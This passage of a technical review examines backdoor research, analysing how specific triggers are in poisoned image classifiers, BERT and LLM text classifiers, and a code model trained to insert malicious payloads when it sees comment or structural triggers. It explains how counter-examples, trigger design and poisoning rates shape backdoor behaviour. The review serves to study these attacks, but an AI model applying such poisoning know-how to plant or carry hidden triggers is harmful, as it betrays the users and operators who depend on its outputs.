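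The first experiments used no counter-examples and varied how many classes the poisoned images came from. With 2,000 poisoned signs from one class, the trigger worked on 67.1% of signs across all 43 classes, compared with 95.8% when the same number came from ten classes. The number of images mattered less than the variety, since cutting it from 2,000 to 200 with a single class lowered the rate only from 67.1% to 54.6%. Poisoned images from ten classes have little in common except the trigger, but those from one class also share that sign's features, so the network may come to rely on those features to some extent even though no label requires it. These rates are averages over five repetitions, so they are more reliable than most results on trigger specificity.

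Tang and colleagues then kept the poisoned images at 2% of the training set, all from one class, and added what they call cover images, which are signs from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Without cover images, the trigger would probably have worked on about 60% of signs, because the rate was 59.9% with 1.5% poisoned images and 63.2% with 2.5%. Adding cover images equal to 0.1% of the training set, or about 40 signs, lowered the off-target rate to 12.1%.

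More cover images helped less and less. The rate was 8.5% at 0.2% of the training set and 5.7% at 0.5%, and from 0.6% onwards it stayed at 4.7% or 4.8%. (The estimate of 60% includes the victim class and the later rates do not, but one class in 43 cannot account for the difference.)

It is unclear how much of the remaining 4.7% is a leak. The paper calls it the misclassification rate outside the source class, which could mean the share of signs that the model assigned to the target class or the share it misclassified in any way. The model misclassified about 3.5% of clean signs, so if the rate covers every kind of error, most of the 4.7% could be unrelated to the trigger.

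Unlike in LOTUS, the counter-examples did not noticeably reduce the trigger's success on its intended class, which stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% with no downward trend as the number of cover images grew. One likely reason is that a road-sign classifier has to recognise the victim class anyway. A network under the LOTUS attack must learn boundaries between groups of airplanes that it needs only for the attack, and it will sometimes place an airplane on the wrong side. It can then reject the right trigger as well as accept a wrong one.

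It is also unclear how well cover images from some classes keep the trigger from working on other non-victim classes. In the models that Tang and colleagues used to test defences on GTSRB, the cover images came from only two classes. A network trained on such data might learn that the trigger works only on the victim class, or merely that it doesn't work on those two. Separate rates for classes with and without cover images would distinguish these cases, but the published results combine the two groups.

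### When the network cannot see the difference

In their input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images used as counter-examples, which carry another image's trigger. Cross-trigger accuracy was only about 10% without counter-examples, 80% when they made up 2.5% of the training images, and 93% when they made up 50%. A small share therefore produced most of the gain, as with the road signs.

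Cross-trigger accuracy also rose when the researchers increased the share of poisoned images, which surprised them. More poisoning could plausibly have made the backdoor activate more readily on any input. Perhaps the network needs to train on many matching pairs of image and trigger before it can recognise a mismatch, but the experiment does not test this.

Counter-examples were useless when the triggers were identical. The trigger generator tends to settle on a single pattern unless training rewards variety. When Nguyen and Tran removed that reward but kept the counter-examples, an image with the pattern sometimes had the target label, as a poisoned example, and sometimes its true label, as a counter-example. No rule can give the same input both labels. The network also failed on clean images, which is odd because contradictory labels on about a fifth of the training images need not prevent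 it from learning the rest. Training the generator at the same time may have contributed. When Nguyen and Tran also removed the counter-examples, the contradiction disappeared and the network learned an ordinary backdoor with one trigger for all images.

A year later, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a trigger that warps every image slightly in the same way. In early versions, the network learned to detect small pixel-level traces left by the warping. A trigger inversion search found scattered pixels that sent images to the target class, so the network evidently did not require the particular warp. They then added counter-examples with a randomly altered warp and the correct label, a method they call noise mode.

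On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 93.55% of images with random warps correctly, compared with 94.15% of clean images. Across eight models, each trained with a different warp as its trigger, accuracy with random warps averaged 93.16%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The gap between clean and randomly warped images was larger in one other setting, where the target for each MNIST digit was the next digit up. That model classified 94.34% of images with random warps correctly, compared with 99.44% of clean ones.

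These accuracies do not measure the effect of noise mode, because the paper reports no corresponding figures for models trained without it. The test is also limited because the trigger is a smooth distortion, while the counter-examples add a separate random shift at each pixel to that distortion. A network could learn to reject the roughness without learning the trigger's exact shape. If the test images had the same roughness, the results are weak evidence of how the network would respond to another smooth warp, which would be a better equivalent of a wrong trigger. *WaNet* is not unusual in this respect. *BELT* (2023) argues that patterns outside the intended design can set off even well-designed triggers.

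Nguyen and Tran also made the warp weaker, until images with the trigger looked much like clean ones. The model's accuracy on clean images and on images with random warps remained stable, but the trigger succeeded less often. They explain that the poisoned images were only 10% of the training set, so the network treated them like a minority of mislabelled images. When a network cannot easily tell the trigger from the counter-examples, specificity can look good because the backdoor has stopped working. An off-target rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the success rate of the right trigger is reported with it.

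### A trigger made of several parts

An attacker may also want a backdoor to activate only when several triggers appear together. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined a slight warp, faint noise and mild sharpening in the same image. They noticed that a network trained on the combination may learn to rely on only one component, so they added training images with a single component and the correct label.

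The complete trigger worked on at least 99.77% of images in each of three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). A single component still worked about 20% to 40% of the time. That is a considerable rate of unintended activation, though Vu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the backdoor activates only when all the components are present.

Vu and colleagues did train models without the single-component counter-examples, but they compared how easy the models were to detect, which does not show how much the counter-examples reduced the leak. The components also differ in strength. When they trained separate models on each component alone, the warp and the sharpening each worked on more than 90% of images in every dataset, but the noise worked on only 10.62% in CIFAR-10 and 10.87% in Tiny-ImageNet. The noise was apparently too faint for the network to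 learn by itself, so if noise alone rarely activates the combined backdoor, the network has not necessarily learned to require the other two components.

The counter-examples in A4O also leave out images with two of the three components. The LOTUS model trained only on single wrong triggers had the same kind of gap, and combinations activated its backdoor 73.88% of the time. Two components might therefore be enough to activate the A4O backdoor on many images, which the 20% to 40% range for single components would not show.

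## Image classifiers with several triggers and several target classes

The LOTUS and A4O backdoors each have a single target class, so without counter-examples their networks had no reason to tell one trigger from another. If each trigger has its own target class, the labels supply a reason. A tester can then measure confusion directly by putting trigger i on test images and counting how many the model assigns to class j:

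C(i, j) = (images that the model assigns to class j when they carry trigger i) ÷ (all images tested with trigger i)

C(i, j) is the ordinary attack success rate when j is the trigger's own target, and a confusion rate when j is another trigger's target.

The model assigns each image to one class, so the rates for one trigger add up to 100% over all classes. A trigger that produces its own target 99% of the time can therefore produce the other targets at most 1% of the time in total. This makes the attack success rate much more informative than it was for LOTUS, where the right trigger and a wrong one could both succeed almost every time. A low success rate is still ambiguous, because the network may have classified the remaining images as it would without the trigger, or it may have assigned them to another trigger's target class.

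### Ten triggers at once

Li and colleagues planted ten triggers from earlier attacks, including a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, an optimised patch (Trojan), a pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture (Blend), wave-like stripes (SIG), a photographic filter, a slight warp, and Nguyen and Tran's input-aware trigger, which Li and colleagues call Dynamic. In the parallel version of the experiment, the network trained on all ten together.

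The paper compares three labelling schemes. In the first, all triggers share a target class. In the second, every trigger changes an image's class to the next one. The third uses random targets, presumably one per trigger. The paper's formula could also mean that each poisoned image had its own random label, but then no trigger could have succeeded much more than 10% of the time. If the targets were drawn independently, some of the ten triggers almost certainly shared a target, which makes the test slightly easier than one with ten different targets.

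The table shows average success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, over ten triggers and four networks.

| Poisoned share of training images | Shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.50 | 88.04 | 86.40 |
| 1% | 82.93 | 38.43 | 65.67 |
| 0.5% | 63.99 | 15.39 | 41.16 |
| 0.2% | 33.25 | 2.97 | 23.28 |

Li and colleagues call it coexistence when several triggers all work in one model. With a shared target and 10% poisoning, coexistence barely lowered the success rate. Ten ResNet-18 networks with one trigger each averaged 97.96%, and a single ResNet-18 with all ten triggers averaged 97.95%.

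Random targets seem to cause a loss of 12 percentage points at the highest poisoning rate, almost all of it from the checkerboard and its perturbed copy. The other eight triggers lost less than 2 points on average.

Other results in the paper also suggest that the network confuses these two patterns. Their success rates add up to between 91% and 96% in each of the four networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They are also among the most successful triggers under the next-class scheme, at 93.75% and 92.75%, where confusing them does no harm because both have the same target on any given image. On a 20-class part of ImageNet, where the checkerboard had no lookalike, it succeeded 91.45% of the time with random targets and 94.05% with a shared one. The average over all five triggers there was about 80% under both schemes. Giving triggers different targets therefore seems to reduce success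 mainly when two of them look alike.

The individual rates are imprecise. With random targets, the percentages appear to come from only about 90 test images per trigger (43.01%, for example, is 40 out of 93), so a rate near 50% could easily be off by 10 points.

In the next-class scheme, the network has to recognise both the trigger and the image's class, but it does not have to tell the triggers apart. At 0.2% poisoning, each trigger appears on about ten of the 50,000 training images, or one per class. Li and colleagues attribute the low success rate to clashes between the many pairings of trigger and target, but the small number of examples might be enough to explain it.

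At low poisoning rates, the eight triggers without a lookalike also succeeded more often with a shared target than with random ones. With 0.5% poisoning, their average success rates were 55.9% and 44.0%, respectively. Perhaps a network that has already linked several odd patterns to one class needs fewer examples to link another. If so, some of this success comes from a lack of specificity, because the network is responding to something the patterns have in common.

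### Triggers planted one after another

In the sequential version, Li and colleagues added a new trigger every ten epochs (passes through the training data). New triggers often overwrote old ones, which then stopped working. The single pixel's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after they added the checkerboard, and to 2.48% after they added Trojan.

Yet the same pixel worked 94.53% of the time in a ResNet-18 that learned all ten triggers together, so the triggers are compatible. According to the paper's formulas, older poisoned images stay in the training set when new ones are added. The network would then have kept training on the pixel with its target label, and the fall to 2.48% would be hard to explain. If each stage instead used only the newest trigger, later training may have erased the network's response to the pixel.

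Li and colleagues also report cross-activation, in which one trigger activates a backdoor planted with another. Their evidence is a grid of success rates in which, according to the caption, each row is a stage of training and each column is a tested trigger. Read that way, the row for the checkerboard stage shows 100% success rates for three triggers that had not yet been planted: Trojan, Blend and Dynamic.

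But the paper also treats the same row as the history of the checkerboard trigger, whose success rate recovered from 45% to 100% when Dynamic was added. Under this reading, the three values of 100% would only mean that the checkerboard still worked, or worked again, after later training. The evidence for three unplanted triggers is therefore weaker than the caption suggests.

Trojan and Dynamic provide better evidence. The two rates that link them are 93.66% and 79.18%. Whichever way the grid is read, one of these is the success rate of Dynamic in a network trained on Trojan but not yet on Dynamic, so a trigger that nobody had planted worked on at least 79.18% of images. Li and colleagues note that both patterns come from optimisation and suspect that their pixels have similar distributions. They do not say which labelling scheme they used here, and if both triggers had the same target class,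 the network never had to learn to tell them apart.

### A blend that set off other triggers

What Li and colleagues call a hybrid trigger combines four triggers: the photographic filter, the checkerboard, Dynamic and the warp. All four together succeeded at least 90% of the time. The filter often worked by itself, while the warp alone reached a success rate of 45.81% early in training and ended at 21.37%.

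Midway through training, Blend and SIG also activated the backdoor, although neither was part of the mixture. By the end of training, they no longer did. Like the mixture, both triggers put a faint pattern over the whole picture, so the network may have responded to almost any overlay at first and become more selective later. That explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that a trigger's specificity can change during training. Testing only the finished network would have missed these activations, and they might have remained if training had stopped early.

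The order of mixing also mattered, as triggers applied early tended to lose their effect. This may be because they were too faint. Each step of the mixing formula keeps 75% of the image so far and adds 25% of the next trigger, so the first of four triggers ends up with a weight of 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 10.5%, while the last has 25%.

### A trigger for every class

With ten triggers of different kinds, a network can often tell them apart by their type. A harder test uses triggers that are all of one kind, with one for every class. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) trained a generator together with the classifier to produce such triggers. Given an image x and a chosen class c, the generator adds a faint noise pattern g(c, x) that depends on both. The classifier is trained to minimise its error on clean images plus a weighted error on images with noise, which are labelled c.

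They tested each image with every class except its own as the target. At 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded 99.7% to 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. Confusion between targets was therefore at most 0.3% on average, even with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. These results apply only to noise added to the image it was made for. A pattern made for one image and class may have a different effect on another image, which Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger test measures.

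For comparison, Doan and colleagues gave each class a fixed patch, with much worse results. At 10% poisoning, the patches produced their target classes 48.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. At 50%, those rates rose to 99.0% and 95.1%, but clean accuracy fell somewhat. The network could therefore distinguish the patches but needed far more poisoned examples to do so.

In another comparison, each class had a different reflection as its trigger. On MNIST, the success rate was 95.4% for one target class and 0.6% for another. The network may have ignored the less successful reflection or confused it with a more successful one. Here too, the success rates do not distinguish between these explanations.

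Hou and colleagues made the triggers for their M-to-N attack from training images of the target classes. To target the class "cat", for example, they would hide greyscale versions of cat images in pictures of other things and label the results "cat". With five target classes and ten triggers for each, the attack succeeded between 95.49% and 99.89% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with two networks per dataset. At most 4.51% of the images in any of these settings could therefore have been assigned to another target class. The attack did not require the network to distinguish the ten triggers for one class, and the network may well have been unable to do so.

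They also re-implemented One-to-N, an older attack whose triggers are different intensities of the same small square. With four targets, it succeeded 99.61% of the time on MNIST, but only 87.35% on CIFAR-10 and 76.34% on GTSRB. Their own attack scored at least 99.70% on all three. A plausible cause of the gap is that the network confused neighbouring intensities, which are hard to tell apart, especially in a photograph. It may also have sometimes failed to detect the fainter squares.

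### Specificity as a design requirement

*FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that a multi-target attack needs. One is "inter-class specificity", which means that triggers for different classes must differ enough for the network to link each one to its own class. The other three are that the network can learn the trigger, that triggers for the same class resemble one another, and that they resemble the natural features of that class.

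The attack keeps every training label correct. Cat pictures carry the cat trigger and the label "cat", so a network could fit the data perfectly while ignoring the triggers. The trigger must therefore be easier for the network to learn than the cat's own features. An autoencoder, a network that produces an image from an image, generates the trigger as noise, and a separate proxy classifier guides its training. The autoencoder is penalised when the proxy assigns an image with noise to the wrong class, and when the image lies far from the centre of its class in the proxy's internal features. A third penalty keeps the noise hard to see.

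The attack has two variants. FSBA trains the noise for each class only on images of that class, after altering them with details from other images. FMBA first trains the noise on images from all the other classes, then fine-tunes it on images of the class itself. With 0.4% of the training images poisoned, both variants succeeded at least 99.33% of the time on three datasets and two networks. Yin and colleagues also report rates for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The lowest is 99.14%, so no trigger on CIFAR-10 could have produced other targets more than 0.86% of the time.

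The variants differ more when the proxy is unlike the victim network. With a vision transformer as the proxy and a DenseNet as the victim, FSBA's success rate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 62.08%, while FMBA's was 99.26%. The specificity of FSBA's noise, or perhaps just its strength, apparently depends on what a particular kind of network responds to.

Yin and colleagues then removed the penalties one at a time, using CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as the proxy and a VGG19 as the victim.

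| Penalty removed | FSBA success rate | FMBA success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 64.68% | 95.51% |
| Distance from class centre | 82.70% | 96.02% |
| Visible noise | 99.86% | 99.99% |

They argue that the distance penalty makes the triggers for one class similar but cannot ensure that they differ from those for other classes, so specificity depends on the wrong-class penalty. The sharp drop in FSBA's success fits this argument, but a trigger that had become too weak to override the picture could explain it equally well, since the 64.68% success rate doesn't show how the model classified the other 35.32% of images. FMBA needed both penalties much less, perhaps because it had already learned to turn images from other classes into the target.

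Some of this noise works even on networks without a backdoor. With 100 possible classes, FMBA noise generated with a ResNet-18 caused a clean VGG19 to assign images to the chosen class 29.72% of the time, and a clean DenseNet 27.28%. The noise evidently contains features that ordinary networks already associate with the target. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a trigger positive if it moves a clean classifier towards the target class. A checkerboard is neutral in this sense because it does not make a clean network classify a dog as a cat.

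Most of these results concern on-target success. Doan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues report it for each target class in their main results, which gives the diagonal of the table C(i, j). Huang and colleagues average it over target classes, which can hide a trigger that fails. If one trigger in 200 never worked, the average would fall by only half a percentage point. The grid from Li and colleagues has many off-diagonal values, but these compare triggers with each other and do not count the classes that each trigger produces. The missing cells of C(i, j) matter little when on-target success is above 99%. They would be most useful for the comparison attacks that partly failed, such as the patches, the reflections and the FSBA ablation.

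### When poisoning one class helps another

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) planted a trigger for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Their baseline triggers, patches with random coloured squares, succeeded 100% of the time with 8,000 poisoned images, or eight per class. On a larger dataset with 2,000 classes, six poisoned images per class gave a 99.98% success rate. A network can therefore distinguish about 2,000 patterns of the same kind almost perfectly.

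The random patches worked either almost always or hardly ever. On ImageNet-1K, their success rate was 2.1% with 5,000 poisoned images and 0.1% with 2,000. The 0.1% rate does not prove that the patches had no effect on the network, because a network that detected a patch but chose one of the 1,000 classes at random would also produce the target class 0.1% of the time.

Their main attack replaces the random patches with patterns that reflect how similar the classes are. A surrogate, a classifier already trained on other data or on clean images, extracts features from sample images of each class. A statistical method compresses these features into 30 dimensions that separate the classes well. In each dimension, a class gets a 1 if its average is above the centre of all the class averages, and a 0 otherwise. Each class's trigger shows its 30 digits as a grid of black and white squares, so similar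 classes, such as two breeds of dog, tend to have similar grids.

With two poisoned images per class, this attack succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the random patches. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues picked 100 classes and poisoned exactly one image for each, then varied the number of poisoned images for the other 900 classes. As that number grew, the success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%, even though each still had only one poisoned image.

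The number of other classes poisoned made little difference. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the success rate for the 100 classes was 72.77% when the remaining poisoned images were spread over 900 other classes, and 67.72% when they were concentrated in another 100. With random patches, poisoning other classes did not help.

The network presumably learned what the individual squares mean, so that a square learned from one breed of dog was also useful for the next. If it had only learned to respond to the corner with the patch, random patches in the same corner should have transferred too, but they did not.

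None of this is off-target activation, because an attack on one of the 100 classes counted as a success only if its trigger produced that class. Triggers can share features during training and still lead to different classes. Their different labels force the network to use whatever distinguishes them, and the shared features can make learning easier.

The common part can also become too large. With 8,000 poisoned images, the coded triggers reached 95.7%, while the random patches reached 100%. Schneider and colleagues say the coded triggers did worse because 30 digits are too few to distinguish all the classes. The number of digits can't be the whole reason, since 30 binary digits allow about a billion codes, and coded triggers of the same length reached 99.73% on the dataset with 2,000 classes. That experiment used a different surrogate, which may have spread the classes more evenly over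 the available codes.

The per-class results also suggest that some codes were too close together. With 5,000 poisoned images, the success rate was 100% for at least half of the 1,000 classes but 0% for at least one. A class would have a rate of 0% if it shared its code with another class and the network always chose the other one. Confirming this explanation would require the off-diagonal cells.

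The lookalike checkerboards and probably the squares of different intensity fit the same pattern. Giving triggers different target classes is a good way to make the network distinguish them, but only if they differ in a way it can detect and has seen often enough. The shared features also make a poisoned dataset harder to clean. Schneider and colleagues point out that checking the images of one important class is not enough, because poisoned images with other labels can supply most of what the network needs to learn the attack on that class.

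## Triggers in text classifiers and language models

Text triggers can be rare words, whole sentences or a particular style of writing. One weakness of a sentence, compared with a coloured patch, is that people use parts of it in ordinary writing. A film reviewer is unlikely to type a long trigger sentence by accident, but could easily type half of it.

### Half a sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, tested this on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They added only parts of this sentence to reviews and ran the same test on a model without a backdoor. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model assigned to the target class.

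| Phrase added to the review | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 95.97 | 6.21 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41 | 6.90 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65 | 6.70 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59 | 5.77 |

Two of the three fragments worked almost as well as the whole sentence, and comparison with the clean model shows that the backdoor caused nearly all of these errors. Yang and colleagues suspect that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words are present. Some words must contribute more than others, because the least effective fragment is also the longest.

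To measure such leaks, they introduced the false triggered rate (FTR). For a phrase S that is not the real trigger, it is:

FTR(S) = (inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they contain S) ÷ (all inputs from other classes tested with S)

A trigger's FTR is the average over fragments of it that people might plausibly write. In practice, Yang and colleagues used five fragments per trigger, after checking that more would hardly change the average. They added each fragment to every test input outside the target class. Using only the reviews that already contained a fragment would have left few inputs, and different ones for each fragment.

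The FTR is an off-target success rate in which the wrong triggers are fragments of the right one. For sentence triggers, it ranged from 55.23% to 72.02% on three collections of reviews, and was 88.00% and 99.23% on two collections of online comments that the model checked for toxic language. On the collection with the 99.23% rate, fragments worked practically as often as the full sentence (99.49%).

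Yang and colleagues built a backdoor that needs three words together, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". Their counter-examples contained two of the three words and kept their correct labels. With this design, the false triggered rate (FTR) fell to between 4.11% and 10.27%, while the full trigger still worked at least 95.66% of the time. On the film reviews, the FTR was 8.35%, not much more than the clean model's rate of about 6% with similar phrases.

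The counter-examples may not account for all of the improvement. The new attack also scattered the trigger words through the text, and it changed only the embeddings of those words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), whereas the sentence attack had changed the whole model.

The new trigger is also broader in one respect, since three other sentences containing the same three words activated the backdoor between 95.70% and 95.80% of the time. This breadth was intended, because it lets an attacker vary the wording. But a reviewer who happens to mention friends, a cinema and a weekend would presumably activate the backdoor too, and the FTR does not count such cases because all three words are present.

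Later training on clean data did not usefully narrow the sentence triggers. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on a different, clean dataset, fragments of the trigger sentences still activated the backdoor between 48.62% and 88.09% of the time. Clean reviews probably contain too few of these fragments to correct the model.

### What later tests measure

Many evaluations of text backdoors had no clean model for comparison. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed subtracting an attack's success rate on a clean model from its success rate on the backdoored model. For attacks that use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, they concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates. Rewriting a text can evidently make a classifier mislabel it even without a backdoor.

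Recent work on language models often counts false activations on ordinary requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies triggers of one to five words in models that can call software tools. On 5,000 general requests, one-word triggers caused false activations 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, two-word triggers 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers 0.1%. The intended triggers worked more than 94% of the time in every setting.

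These rates are low, but they measure something different from the FTR. Most ordinary requests contain no part of the trigger, so they hardly test partial triggers. If two of the five words were enough to activate the backdoor every time, and those two words appeared together in one request in a thousand, the false activation rate would still be 0.1%. The test shows how often ordinary users would activate the backdoor by accident, which also matters, but not how much of the trigger the model requires.

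### James Bond and his neighbours

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted two-word names as triggers in three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The models classified texts, for example by sentiment. In one experiment, each model learned three triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", all with the same target label. Each trigger appeared in 150 training examples, or 3% of the total.

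The three triggers succeeded between 88.21% and 98.82% of the time, and each was within 2 percentage points of its success rate in a model trained on that trigger alone. Another pair of names that was not a trigger, "Tom Jerry", produced the target label about 20% of the time. That is roughly the models' ordinary error rate, so they had not simply learned to respond to any two names.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. The success rates can't establish this because the triggers share a target, so the rates would be just as high if the model had learned a feature that all three triggers share and "Tom Jerry" lacks.

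A second experiment does show triggers merging. The researchers found names with embeddings close to that of "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and planted several of them together. For comparison, they trained other models on names further away. The table gives success rates in percent for LLaMA 3.2-3B, one of the three models.

| Phrase in the input | Trained on "James Bond" alone | Trained with close names | Trained with distant names |
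|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.21 |
| "James" | 42.73 | 70.90 | 43.00 |
| "Bond" | 40.76 | 51.81 | 44.81 |
| "James" and "Bond", one word between | 74.28 | 89.09 | 70.34 |
| "James" and "Bond", twenty words between | 43.72 | 86.43 | 45.73 |

In the first column, a single name works about 40% of the time, roughly twice the ordinary error rate. "James" and "Bond" have to be close together, since putting twenty words between them reduces the success rate to about that of "James" alone. The order matters too, because "Bond James" works much less often. Altered versions such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" work less often than the original but still have a noticeable effect.

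Close names made the trigger much less specific. "James" alone now succeeded 70.90% of the time, and the distance between the two words hardly mattered. Distant names had almost no such effect, so simply having more triggers was not the cause. The other two models show a similar difference for "James", with rates of 71.73% against 43.58% and 80.11% against 53.49%.

This result is unsurprising because the triggers share a target. If "James Bond", "Jim Bar" and "John Land" all lead to one label, a rule that responds to short English first names fits much of the poisoned data. But the comparison includes only the planted triggers and their parts. Testing an unplanted name like "Tom" would show whether the rule extends to first names in general.

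Independent effects of "James" and "Bond" may also explain the success over long distances more simply than the model remembering the pair, but they can't account for the results of both models. If "James" worked 70.90% of the time and "Bond" independently worked 51.81% of the time, at least one of them would work in about 86% of inputs, which is almost exactly the rate with twenty words in between. For the model trained on "James Bond" alone, the same calculation predicts 66%, but the measured rate was 43.72%.

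Some attackers want their triggers to be interchangeable. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) aims to let groups of users with different vocabularies activate the same backdoor. For example, British users might write "lorry" where Americans write "truck". The attack trains the model to respond to one artificial embedding, then moves the embeddings of several ordinary words towards it so that each word produces the same internal signal.

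A comparison between "truck" and "lorry" would find no specificity here, but the attack would have worked as intended. A leak would occur if other words activated the backdoor. Yan and colleagues warn that this can happen in ordinary attacks with several triggers, because the triggers' meanings can overlap so much that the model reacts to clean text. They present their single artificial embedding as a way to reduce the risk.

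### Comments and code changes

A July 2026 preprint, with no known peer review, tests triggers with different effects in a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python code. The researchers left the model's original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a set of small added matrices. Each trigger was meant to make the model insert a particular line of malicious code, called the payload.

Three of the triggers were comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review. The other five changed the code but not what it does: they renamed a variable, renamed a function, replaced a number with a sum, added a check that always passes, or added a block that never runs. One model learned the three comments and another learned the five structural triggers. In each case, 5% of the training examples, 885 in total, were poisoned.

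The researchers then showed the model each trigger and searched its output for each payload. The table shows the average rates for the right and wrong payloads, and their ratio, the Trigger Specificity Index (TSI).

| | Comment triggers | Structural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Right payload | 89.3% | 29.2% |
| Wrong payload | 0.33% | 23.4% |
| TSI | 268 | 1.25 |
| Any payload on clean prompts | 2.0% | 17.5% |

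They conclude that the model learned precisely which payload goes with each comment, but learned little more from the structural triggers than to write malicious code when the input looks unusual.

The TSI of 268 is imprecise, like any TSI with a tiny off-target rate. Three triggers give six combinations of a trigger with a wrong payload. With 100 prompts per combination, the wrong-payload rate of 0.33% is two outputs out of 600. If the outputs are independent, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.04% to 1.2%, so the TSI could be anywhere from about 75 to 2,200. With 200 prompts per combination, the same rate is four outputs out of 1,200, the interval is 0.09% to 0.85%, and the TSI could be anywhere from about 105 to 980.

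Even the lowest of these values is far above the structural TSI, whose interval with 100 prompts is about 1.1 to 1.5, so the comments were clearly much more specific. There is no sign that a wrong comment activated anything, because clean prompts produced one of the three payloads 2.0% of the time, or about 0.7% for each. Subtracting that baseline would reduce the off-target rate to zero or less, and the TSI would have no meaningful value.

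### Five triggers with three payloads

The structural TSI has a different problem. The five triggers had only three payloads between them. The renamed variable and the extra check shared one, the renamed function and the unused block shared another, and only the number trigger had its own.

Four of the 20 combinations that count as off target therefore involve the correct payload. If the model never made a mistake and all five triggers worked equally often, those four would have the same rate as the on-target combinations and the other 16 would have a rate of zero. The off-target average would then be a fifth of the on-target average, so a perfectly specific model would have a TSI of 5. The comment triggers had no such ceiling, so 268 and 1.25 are not on the same scale.

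The researchers argue that shared payloads make their estimate of confusion conservative. They are right that sharing hides some mistakes, because a model that mistakes a renamed variable for an extra check still writes the right payload. But sharing also causes some correct outputs to be counted as confusion. If the four combinations with the correct payload matched the on-target average of 29.2%, the other 16 would average about 22%, and the TSI for those 16 alone would be about 1.33. The model would still confuse the triggers badly, though slightly less than the published figure suggests.

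The renamed variable produced its own payload in 38% of outputs, and in 35% when the researchers counted the same payload under the extra check. The two figures presumably come from separate batches of outputs. The other shared payload appeared in 29% and 25%, and the number trigger's payload in 16%.

Each shared payload occurred twice as often in training as the unshared one. A model that responded to all unusual inputs in the same way might therefore produce the three payloads in a ratio of 2 : 2 : 1. The averages here are 36.5%, 27% and 16%, or about 2.3 : 1.7 : 1, so the specific trigger seems to have increased the right payload's share only slightly.

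Its behaviour without a trigger explains only some of the confusion. Clean prompts produced a payload 17.5% of the time. If those payloads were divided in the same 2:2:1 ratio, the average cell would have a rate of roughly 6%, compared with the 23.4% measured for wrong payloads. Subtracting 6% from both rates raises the TSI only to about 1.3. The structural triggers made malicious code more likely, but which payload appeared depended little on which trigger was used.

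### Triggers the model had never seen

In the preprint, the researchers tested five models, each trained on one structural trigger. They showed every model all five triggers and counted outputs with any payload. They report that in four models, the unfamiliar triggers activated the backdoor between 35% and 55% of the time. The percentages below show how often each model wrote a payload.

| Model trained on | Own trigger | Other four triggers |
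|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | 58 | 42–50 |
| Renamed function | 5 | 0–7 |
| Number as a sum | 45 | 45–49 |
| Extra check | 63 | 47–55 |
| Unused block | 46 | 35–55 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that a model trained on one change learns to react to any change, because the researchers don't report how often these models write a payload when there is no trigger. The table of single-trigger results has a column for clean prompts, but it has no values for the poisoned models. The researchers assume a rate of 0.5% to 2%, but those are the rates for models trained on comments at 1% and 5% poisoning. The model trained on all five structural triggers had a rate of 17.5%.

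The model trained on the number trigger wrote a payload for 45% to 49% of prompts, whichever trigger was present. It may have learned to react to any unusual code, or it may write a payload nearly half the time even on ordinary code, in which case the trigger would have had no effect. A test on clean prompts would distinguish the two.

The same gap affects a test in which the researchers altered the extra check. Changing the message inside it left the success rate at 52% to 55%, and rewriting the condition reduced it only to 46%. They take this as a sign that the model learned a broad pattern, but the same results would occur if the model often wrote payloads without any check.

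The renamed function seems to be an exception, because the model trained on it rarely responded to the other triggers. The researchers suggest that a changed function name is easier for the model to distinguish. But this model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, less often than to the number trigger (7%). Because it rarely wrote a payload at all, its off-target rates would be low whether or not it had learned to distinguish the triggers.

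Another table in the preprint gives a success rate of 55.5% for what should be the same model and trigger. The other four models differ by at most 5.5 points between the two tables, so sampling error can't explain this model's 50-point gap. Perhaps the researchers loaded the wrong model or applied the trigger incorrectly in one of the tests. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result for the renamed function isn't evidence for a specific structural trigger.

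### More triggers or more examples

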